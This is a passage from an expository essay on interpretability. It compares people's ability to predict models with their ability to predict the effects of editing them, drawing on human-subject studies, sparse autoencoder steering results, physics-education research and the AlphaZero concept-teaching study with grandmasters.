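So neither ability logically guarantees the other. The person with the formula can pass a what-if test and fail an anticipation test, much like physics students who calculate well but predict badly, and the person with the dials can do the reverse. But these people are invented, so we can give them any mixture of abilities. Real people who learn the formula may also come to picture the dials, in which case they would rarely have one ability without the other.

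### Simulation and what-if questions in the same people

Most experiments on this subject use a distinction from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Later researchers have often reversed the second task by making a change and asking what the model would then do. Either way, the two tasks differ in whether the question involves a change, not in whether people may calculate.

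In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave each participant three kinds of question about sets of rules. The rules specified which foods or medicines suited different aliens in different circumstances, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In a simulation question, people read some facts about an alien and chose a meal that would satisfy it. In a verification question, they judged whether a particular meal would satisfy it. In a counterfactual question, they judged whether changing one of the facts would change the alien's satisfaction with the meal. The researchers kept 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

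In all six experiments, people did worst on the counterfactual questions. Their odds of answering correctly were about one-fifth to two-thirds of their odds on simulation questions, and correct answers took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer. Guessing can't explain the difference, because counterfactual questions had only two possible answers and so were easier to guess.

Lage and colleagues think people probably worked out first what the rules implied and then considered the change. If so, simulating was one step in answering the what-if question, and the additional steps gave people more chances to go wrong. This fits Weld and Bansal's claim that simulation is enough for what-if questions only if "enough" means that a person could answer them with sufficient care. It is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate, because a task can be harder without taking a different kind of understanding,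 as long division is harder than short division. To show that the abilities are separate, researchers need to find people who have one and lack the other, which they can't do from average scores for each task.

The study of 1,000 people from the last section comes closer, because it counts how many people got both tasks right. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Every participant ran three small models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a tiny neural network. For the last two, a worksheet led people through the arithmetic. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the model's new answer. They could see their earlier working, but the worksheet had no spaces for doing it again. The table gives the results for the 930 people who passed a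 simple addition check and said they had fully tried.

| Model | Simulated it correctly | Answered the what-if question correctly | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The 54% accuracy on what-if questions about the neural network is not reliably better than that.

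We can also calculate from these counts that 61% of the people who simulated the neural network correctly got the what-if question right, compared with 43% of those who simulated it wrongly. The figures are 72% and 46% for the logistic regression, and 83% and 59% for the decision tree. People who succeeded at one task were therefore more likely to succeed at the other, but many succeeded at only one. It is hard to say how many of them really had only one ability. With the neural network, 41% of people got exactly one of the two questions right, but half would have done so if everyone had guessed.

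Participants also spent much less time on the what-if questions than on simulation, which Slack and colleagues take as a sign that people were not rerunning the whole model. If so, the task was close to an anticipation test, since people had to see what a small change would do largely without recalculating. They did about as well on it as on full simulation for the decision tree and the logistic regression, but not for the neural network. One plausible reason is that changing one input of a weighted sum shifts the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, whereas in a neural network it may also switch a hidden unit on or off.

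### Changing a prediction without being able to predict it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found a clearer separation between the two abilities in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their 173 participants read hotel reviews and guessed whether a model would label each one genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. Each person did this for 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Some groups saw explanations during training, but none did during the test.

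One of the models was a classifier based on BERT. The most useful explanation of it came from a simple weighted-sum model that the researchers had trained to imitate it, and that agreed with it on 88% of a large set of other reviews. People given this explanation saw the 20 words that the simple model most strongly associated with each label, and highlighting on the words that mattered in each training review. In the test, they reversed the classifier's label for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had no explanation. But they were no better at guessing the label beforehand: over the whole study, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 57% for people without an explanation.

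These people seem to have learned that certain words push the classifier towards "genuine" or "fake", without learning how all the words in a review combine. Arora and colleagues had expected something like this. They argue that simulating a model is very hard after a few examples, and that a person may know some of the associations it relies on without knowing how they combine. Weld and Bansal's converse fails because of this kind of limited what-if knowledge.

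The editing task only partly tests what-if prediction, though, because participants saw the classifier's confidence change as they edited. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they could often succeed by trial and error, and someone could reverse a label without correctly predicting the effect of any single edit. People without an explanation could also use trial and error, so it doesn't account for the gap between the groups. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study might have missed a small improvement in guessing labels.

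The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. LIME and integrated gradients, two popular methods for highlighting important words, did not help people with either task. An experiment that used only these methods would have produced no evidence that the two abilities are separable.

Hase and Bansal (2020) also found in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that an explanation could help with changed inputs in particular. They collected over 2,100 responses to forward and counterfactual simulation questions. LIME helped with both kinds of question on tabular data, while prototype explanations, which are based on typical examples, helped with counterfactual questions on both tabular data and text. Arora and colleagues note that people doing forward simulation had to remember explanations from an earlier training phase, which they reported finding difficult, while people answering counterfactual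 questions could see the explanation of the original input. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from having to remember the explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a later protocol that makes it easier to tell what an explanation contributes. A predictor sees a question, a model's answer to it and a changed question about the same text, then predicts the model's answer to the changed question. The predictor does this first without an explanation and then with one, and only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour. This comparison is sensible because people can answer many what-if questions from general knowledge. For example, anyone who can read a clock can answer such questions about the clock network's sums.

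### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who know how a model behaves also notice when it behaves badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports their four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a weighted-sum model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

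People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But seeing the weights didn't help people notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms too high. People who had seen the weights, whether there were two or eight, stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who hadn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

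Someone who has seen the weight for bathrooms can say exactly how a third bathroom would change the model's prediction. But many participants failed to see that this answer was absurd for a one-bedroom apartment. Spotting the mistake takes knowledge of apartments as well as of the model, so it does not test either the manipulation account or the anticipation account. It does show that people who can predict a model well may not recognise where it will go wrong.

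The researchers attribute this to the weights giving people too much to take in. In the fourth experiment, some participants were told in a note that certain apartments were unusual, and for them seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. So people probably had the knowledge they needed but did not think to use it. The same may be true of what-if tests in general, because the tester chooses the question. A person who can say what would happen without the 150-degree circle may never have thought to ask.

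### Predicting what activates a unit

All these experiments changed a model's input, such as a word in a review or an alien's circumstances. The manipulation account, as it applies to representations, is about changes inside a network. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) came closer to this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a type of network often used to classify images. A feature visualisation is a synthetic picture meant to show what a unit in such a network responds to.

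Participants studied reference pictures of this kind for one unit. They then saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to pick the copy where the covering would change the unit's activation less. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that if the pictures give people a causal understanding of the unit, people should be able to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. The researchers avoided asking about activations directly because participants might know nothing about machine learning.

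*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a study that followed this design closely. Each of the 191 participants saw one of three kinds of reference picture or none. The group without pictures is essential because a person might do better than chance by assuming that the unit responds to the most prominent object in the photograph.

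Asking people to predict how a unit will respond when part of a photograph is covered is a good test of whether they know what activates the unit. But covering part of the photograph changes only the unit's input, so a participant could get every question right without knowing what the network would do if a researcher switched the unit off. Researchers face the same problem with language models, because they usually describe a feature by looking at what activates it and then use that description to decide which feature to steer.

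### Features that stay silent

A description may not even predict activation well. If a feature's most strongly activating texts are all harmful requests, "harmful requests" will seem a good description even if many other harmful requests don't activate the feature. Researchers usually check a description with a detection score, typically from a model judge.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and had it write 10 new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. They didn't give the language model a description of the feature, so that a bad description couldn't lower the score.

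They applied the method to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that seemed easiest to describe failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. The proportion among all features could well be different, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which may have left them with simpler features. Sensitivity was also lower on average in larger autoencoders.

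Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts were bad examples. They showed people 102 texts without saying where each came from, and asked how similar each one was to a feature's activating texts. People rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. The problem in these cases was not that people misunderstood the description. Someone who is told that a feature responds to harmful requests, and expects it to respond to a new one, has drawn the right conclusion from the description even if the feature doesn't activate.

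Some of these failures have a known cause. An autoencoder keeps few features active at once, so a feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a more specific one for algebra is active. A person who knew this could predict some of the gaps, but she would also have to know about the neighbouring features.

### From activation to effect

Even a perfect description of when a feature is active would not tell a person what steering it does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a proof of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Let *F*(*x*) be a model's output when its activation is *x*, for example a measure of how likely the model thinks a certain word is. On ordinary prompts, the activations vary in some directions and not in others. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to every direction in which they vary, and an activation *x*<sub>1</sub> that occurs on some ordinary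 prompt, and define

*F*′(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

On ordinary prompts, the added term is always zero, so *F*′ and *F* give the same output. But if a researcher steers by adding *u* to the activation, the output of *F*′ changes by ζ · *u* more than the output of *F*. As long as *u* points at least partly in a new direction, we can choose ζ to give this difference any size and either sign. Someone who had seen only ordinary prompts could not tell the two models apart, so they could not predict even whether steering would raise or lower the output.

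The clock network has a simpler version of this problem. In an ordinary sum, hour 9 is always at 9 on both circles. A swap that moves it on only one circle creates a combination that no ordinary sum produces. Even with a complete record of the network's activations on all 144 sums, a person would still need to know how the network uses the circles to work out what the swap does.

The proof leaves open whether activations are a good guide to effects in practice. Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of a language model and an autoencoder by switching off single features and checking whether the output rose or fell. A probe fitted to the activations predicted the direction correctly in only 17 to 35% of the cases where there was any effect. This is worse than chance, perhaps partly because the probe looked only at the last position in the prompt, and so predicted no change for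 a feature that was active only at earlier positions. The gradient, which is the slope of the output as the activation changes, predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. Researchers with access to the network's internals can calculate the gradient, so the effects were not especially hard to predict, but the activations were the wrong evidence to use.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that the activation evidence ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it is not typical evidence, but it shows how much a ranking by activation can differ from a ranking by effect. They also cite four earlier studies in which the two kinds of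 evidence rarely agreed.

These results limit what people can learn from a description, although they aren't evidence about people's abilities because they compare statistics with what happened in the models. If a description covers only when a feature is active, even a very able person can't reliably predict from it what steering will do. She may do better than Guo and colleagues' probe, because she also knows something about the world and how language models usually behave. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model's answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Many people would have expected something about transport, but that expectation depends on the feature affecting the output as its description suggests.

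*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* calls a feature interpretable only if it reliably activates on a human concept and manipulating it changes that concept in the output. The paper repeats some of Anthropic's work, using Llama 3.1 and publicly available autoencoders, and succeeds in extracting features and steering with them. But the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A person who knew a feature's description but not these details would often be wrong about what steering it would do.

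Results from models that process images are more encouraging. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found features for bird markings and report that changing them changed the model's classification of the species as expected. In a task where the model labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the rest. These are demonstrations with chosen features, so they show that a description can predict an effect, but not how often it does.

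Descriptions of images can also be wrong in ways that activations don't reveal. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two features that activate on the same parts of nearly the same images, though one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To tell them apart, the researchers weakened or strengthened each feature and turned the result back into an image, so that anyone could see what had changed.

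Gu and colleagues then tested whether seeing these changes helps to predict activation, the reverse of predicting an effect from a description of activation. A model judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, chose which of two images activated a feature more. For one vision model and a collection of bird photographs, it was right 63% of the time with a written description, 73% with examples of images that did and didn't activate the feature, and 75% with those examples and the edited images. Across three collections of birds and cars and two vision models, adding the edited images to the examples improved accuracy by between 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. On a more general collection, adding them slightly improved accuracy with one vision model and slightly reduced it with the other. So seeing what changing a feature does helped only a little in predicting when the feature is active, at least for a model judge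 that already had good examples.

### The same people and the same representations

Among the human experiments, only those on single units involved representations inside a network, and they tested only what activates a unit. In the work on features, which does study such representations, people at most judged whether texts were alike. To find out whether the manipulation account and the anticipation account describe different abilities, researchers would have to give the same people both tests on the same representations.

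Researchers should also avoid changing two things at once. If people did well on a quick question about the ordinary network but badly on a slow question about an edited one, nobody could tell whether the edit or the longer calculation was responsible. It would be better to ask both quick and slow questions about both versions, as in this example for the clock network.

| | Ten seconds, no pencil | A pencil and plenty of time |
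|---|---|---|
| The network as it is | Which wrong hours come closest to winning? | How far ahead is the right hour? |
| The network after an edit | Which errors become more common without the 150-degree circle? | What is 9 plus 5 if hour 9 moves to hour 10's position on that circle? |

A trained network that adds numbers, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, would suit a first experiment, because researchers know how it works and can find the right answers by running every edit. Participants would all learn the same description, except for a control group that would learn none, to show how well people do with general knowledge alone. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with features from a large language model, since people may find the circles in the addition network unusually easy to picture.

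Each person would also have to answer many questions of each kind. Slack and colleagues asked one question per task for each model, so luck had a large influence on who seemed to have which ability. Statisticians express this problem with the formula

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √(*R*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>),

where *r* is the correlation between two tests and *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are their reliabilities, which say how consistently each test ranks the same people. If both tests measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will have a correlation of only 0.5. Researchers who ignored this might conclude that they had found two abilities when they had found one ability and two short tests.

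If people who do well with a pencil often do badly without one, whether or not the question involves an edit, then anticipating without calculation is a separate ability, as the anticipation account implies. If people who can predict the ordinary network often fail on the edited one, with or without a pencil, then knowing what a change would do is the separate ability. If some people can name the right errors within ten seconds but still get the swap wrong after an hour with a pencil, while others do the opposite, then neither ability requires the other. But if everyone who passes the slow questions about edits also passes the quick questions, and some people pass only the quick ones, then manipulation would seem to require foresight.

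## Whether each ability can be taught

People have to learn a description of the network before anyone can compare the two abilities in them, and being told the description may not be enough. A person may remember that the clock network adds angles on two circles and still not know what would happen without the 150-degree circle. If intelligibility depends on skill, she may only need practice, so it would be premature to call the representation unintelligible to her.

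### Understanding and testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by testimony, meaning by telling them something. Testimony often passes on knowledge. For example, a traveller can learn when the last train leaves by asking a reliable clerk. Linda Zagzebski argues in *On Epistemology* (2009) that understanding is different. A good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand, but the student has to take the last step herself. Alison Hills, who writes mainly about moral understanding, reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks that understanding why something is so involves several abilities, such as giving the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A person can believe an explanation she has heard without gaining these abilities.

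Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy to pass on, because a hearer who already has the necessary abilities may need only to be told a fact. For example, a trigonometry teacher who is told how the clock network places and scores the hours could probably soon work out what deleting a circle does. Stephen Grimm adds that knowledge can also be hard to pass on, so knowledge and understanding differ less in this respect than they seem to. Federica Malfatti argues that a speaker can even give a hearer understanding that the speaker lacks, by passing on a theory the hearer can use.

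*Understanding Is a Process* reports criteria for understanding from the philosopher Michael Hannon. By these criteria, understanding is an achievement that people do not gain simply by receiving information, it comes in degrees, and it shows itself in abilities, especially the ability to grasp connections. Boyd can accept all of these criteria, even though they seem to favour Zagzebski and Hills. The trigonometry teacher receives information and then uses skills that took her years to acquire to work with it.

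Both sides can therefore agree that the same sentence will make the clock network intelligible to some people and not to others. They disagree about whether to credit the sentence or the hearer. So when researchers find that people can't use a description, they should also test whether those people could use it after an hour's training. Anyone who claims that a representation is intelligible should state how much training they are assuming.

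### Lessons with the clock network

One way to teach what-if reasoning is to have a learner predict the effect of a change to the network, then make the change and see the result. For example, she moves hour 9 to hour 10's position on the 150-degree circle and asks for 9 plus 5. The answer changes from 2 to 3, which suggests that only that circle matters. She then moves hour 9 to hour 11's position and predicts that the answer will be 4. Instead, 2 and 4 tie, because an answer two hours off scores 0.5 lower on either circle. The first swap was misleading because the 150-degree circle outweighs the other only when the two point to neighbouring hours.

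The teacher could have explained this in a sentence, but then neither of them would have discovered the learner's mistaken rule. To avoid producing another memoriser, the teacher should end the lesson with a kind of change the learner hasn't practised, such as a change of weight if she has only made swaps.

To teach anticipation, the teacher could work through a few cases aloud, then present new ones, allow ten seconds for each forecast and reveal the right answer. A learner who has studied the two dials will probably rank the wrong hours by counting how many marks each is from the right hour on each dial and adding the two counts. The teacher could then replace the 150-degree dial with a 90-degree one, on which neighbouring hours are a quarter-turn apart and hours four apart share a position. The learner's rule ranks hours one off and hours four off equally, because both are 4 marks away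 in total. But hours one off score 0.87 and hours four off score only 0.5. From this she can learn that some marks lower the score more than others. The first mark away from the right hour on a dial lowers it by 0.13, and the third lowers it by 0.5.

Such lessons could also help show whether the two abilities are separate. Researchers could train one group on interventions and another on quick forecasts, then test everyone on both. If each group improved only at what it had practised, it would be hard to argue that both skills depend on a single ability.

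### Physics students who can calculate

Physics teachers have long had students who learn to calculate without learning what to expect. Around 1990, Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, found that many of his students could solve standard textbook problems but not simple qualitative questions about the same physics. In one exam, he set two questions about electric circuits. One required students to calculate currents and voltages. The other, which needed hardly any calculation, required them to say how closing a switch would affect the brightness of some light bulbs. They did considerably better on the calculation question.

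Closing a switch is an intervention, so the second question was also a what-if question. The students struggled to say which way things would change when they had no routine calculation to follow, so they were not simply good at manipulation and bad at anticipation.

Mazur had been prompted by other physicists' test of this kind of reasoning. David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published its successor, the Force Concept Inventory, in 1992. It now has 30 multiple-choice questions about forces and motion. None requires calculation, and the wrong options come from common misconceptions, such as the belief that a truck exerts the greater force when it collides with a car. The forces are equal, but a student who has memorised Newton's third law may still choose the truck.

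Richard Hake used the inventory and an earlier version of it to compare teaching methods in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998). Because classes start at different levels, he measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved,

*g* = (after − before) / (100 − before),

where "before" and "after" are the class's average percentage scores. A class that goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because it has made up half of what it lacked. Hake collected results for 6,542 students in 62 courses. In 14 courses taught mainly through lectures and standard problems, the average gain was 0.23. In 48 courses where students regularly worked on concepts and got immediate feedback from teachers or from each other, it was 0.48.

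Mazur's method is close to a lesson in forecasting. He asks the class a qualitative question, and the students commit to an answer. They then argue with their neighbours and answer again before he explains. Catherine Crouch and Mazur later reported that his students' gain on the inventory was about 0.25 in 1990, when he still lectured, and about 0.49 in 1991, after he changed his method.

Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and he relied on teachers who volunteered their results. Teachers who try new methods may also be more enthusiastic. But the difference is large, and it suggests that people can learn to predict how physical systems behave, that explanation alone often teaches this skill poorly, and that practice with feedback helps.

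Researchers could write a similar inventory for a network. For the clock network, one question might be which incorrect hours the network scores highest, with the neighbouring hours as a tempting wrong option. Good wrong options would be harder to write for a feature in a large language model, because nobody has spent years collecting misconceptions about it.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

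Unlike physics teachers, interpretability researchers may have to teach people something that nobody understands yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

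Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They assume that the network encodes it as a direction in activation space, and they look for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a deliberate series of moves. To find those that AlphaZero learned late in training, they started from positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. From each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero judges best and several worse lines. The researchers then looked for a direction *v* along which the activations are higher in the best line than in a worse one:

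minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* up to *T*,

where *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are a layer's activations *t* moves into the best line and the worse line. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the sizes of *v*'s coordinates, and making it small leaves most of them at zero, so that the concept contains little irrelevant information. (In practice the difference must exceed some margin, or a vector of zeros would do.)

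If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also compared the best line with worse lines that branch off from it a few moves later, so fewer directions fit by accident.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, AlphaZero's games covered 6,771 and the human games 6,544. The raw board positions covered almost the same number, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference. The extra directions suggest that these layers may contain something people could learn, but a direction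 that human games don't use may not correspond to any idea about chess.

The method produces many vectors, some of which represent ideas that people already have or that apply to only one position. The researchers first removed those that they could not teach to another AI:

1. They collected positions in which the same vector distinguishes AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. They call these prototypes.
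2. As a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move preferences on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

For the concepts they kept, training on prototypes helped much more than training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

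They then measured how novel each remaining concept was by trying to rebuild its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of main directions in human games. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>h</sup> are the human directions and *u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>a</sup> AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

min<sub>β</sub> ‖*v* − Σ β<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>h</sup>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖*v* − Σ γ<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>a</sup>‖²,

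which is the error that remains with the human directions minus the error that remains with AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if this was positive however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, so of every thousand candidates about 17 survived both filters.

A concept that passes the teachability filter may still be impossible for any human to learn. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and much of the same training, so it could probably use the prototypes in ways that a person could not. Concepts that fail the filter, though, are unlikely to be worth a grandmaster's time.

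### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They chose players this strong because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn concepts from beyond it. In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Each puzzle was a prototype, and its solution was AlphaZero's move. In the second phase, the grandmasters saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and gave each grandmaster different concepts.

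The researchers gave the grandmasters no name or description for any concept and did not tell them which concept a puzzle belonged to. The teaching therefore contained almost no testimony. Chess coaches often teach this way, by setting puzzles that share a theme.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
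| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 puzzle |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 puzzles |

The fourth grandmaster's final score may be slightly lower than the table shows. The journal article gives it as 7 out of 15, but the improvement it reports, 6 percentage points, fits 7 out of 16. The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives 44%, which also fits 7 out of 16.

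All four improved, but the percentages make the gains look more reliable than they are. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the teaching than before. The first grandmaster's gain is the most impressive. If teaching had made no difference and the five solutions had fallen at random among the 24 puzzles, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five being in the later set. But this is the best of four results, so it is somewhat less surprising than it seems.

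Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because it can't be less than about 0.3 if the changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls. A cruder check is to ignore the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a rise about 5% of the time. The results are therefore modest evidence of learning, and Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

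The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The puzzles changed between the phases, and with so few of them, one set could easily have been harder than the other. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but think this is less likely because such experienced players look for unobvious ideas anyway.

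In some training runs, the researchers gave the AI student random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. They could do the same with a second group of grandmasters. If that group improved as much as the first, the grandmasters would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not about the particular concepts.

The preprint reports that a grandmaster who chose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason got no credit. A strong move that differed from AlphaZero's also counted as wrong. The second rule would be unfair in a test of chess skill, but it is more reasonable in a test of what people have learned about AlphaZero, because the task is then to predict what the program does.

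### Predicting AlphaZero and changing it

The grandmasters' task was closer to an anticipation test than to a what-if test, because they had to foresee what the unaltered program would play in positions they had not seen. According to the preprint, they worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third, or about ten minutes for each new puzzle. They no doubt calculated many variations, but they could not reproduce AlphaZero's search or its network's activations, so they still had to skip most of what the program does.

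Correctly predicting a chess move may also have little to do with understanding the representation. Anyone who can read a clock can predict the clock network's sums, and a stronger chess player will more often choose the same move as AlphaZero, regardless of what she knows about its vectors. The grandmasters' scores are connected to particular directions in the network only through the way the puzzles were selected.

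It is hard to say what the grandmasters learned, as two puzzles for the same concept show. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and only then retreated it to that square. The provocation seems to waste a move, but it weakens the position of Black's king, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. In the other puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

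This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit that their description may not capture it fully and that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also found that the concept's vector was related to the vectors for gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are ideas that already have names. Those ideas fit the puzzles, but a player could not identify AlphaZero's moves from them alone.

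A grandmaster who follows the first puzzle can answer a what-if question about the chess position, which is the network's input. For example, they can say what would happen to the queen sacrifice if the pawn had not moved. A what-if question about the representation would instead be which move AlphaZero would play if somebody strengthened or deleted the concept's vector. The researchers never asked the grandmasters such a question.

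The preprint describes experiments in which the researchers amplified concept vectors, but only in AlphaZero and only for strategic themes that people had already labelled, not for the concepts they taught to the grandmasters. So the study offers some evidence that people can learn to anticipate a network's behaviour from examples, but none about whether they can learn to predict the effects of changing its representations. It also does not establish whether the taught vectors influence AlphaZero's choice of move, since a vector can distinguish good lines from bad ones without causing the program to prefer them.

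The researchers could fill this gap with fairly little work. After the lessons, they could amplify the vector for the provoked weakness and ask the grandmasters whether AlphaZero would become more or less likely to provoke the pawn, and in which other positions its choice would change. Schut and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which people play their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. They expect this to help people understand why AlphaZero rejected their ideas. It probably would help, but it again changes only AlphaZero's input, not the vector.

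### Whether the teacher has to understand

If the grandmasters did learn something, one could argue that AlphaZero understood it first. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) propose two conditions, either of which they think is enough for a machine to count as having gained scientific understanding. The first is de Regt's criterion with the added requirement that the machine use the consequences it recognises in a new context. The second is that the machine "can transfer its understanding to a human expert". They reason that people also recognise understanding in each other by having the other person pass it on.

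Krenn and colleagues turn this into a test with three participants. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If their explanations are not trivial, and the referee can't tell a difference in quality between them in a variety of contexts, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher has scientific understanding. They note that their test, like the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, will not always give a clear result.

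The second condition is hard to apply because a machine can transfer *its* understanding only if it has some. If we loosen the condition to require only that a person gains understanding from the machine, too many machines qualify. In one of Krenn and colleagues' own examples, a computer search for new quantum optics experiments found one that produced considerably more entanglement (a quantum connection between particles) than anyone expected. The researchers studied the result, worked out the principle behind it, and can now use that principle without any computation. Krenn and colleagues class the search program as a source of inspiration. They do not say that it understood the principle, and they report that they found no machine that had yet gained scientific understanding itself.

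AlphaZero's role in the chess study was similar. Schut and colleagues, not the program, decided what to teach, chose the puzzles and noticed when a grandmaster had missed the point, though they were not sure what the concepts were. Krenn and colleagues had written in 2022 that the concepts recovered so far from networks such as AlphaZero were already known, and that the main challenge was to extract unknown ones. The chess study was an attempt to do so, and its success or failure is better evidence about the grandmasters and the extraction method than about whether AlphaZero understands chess.

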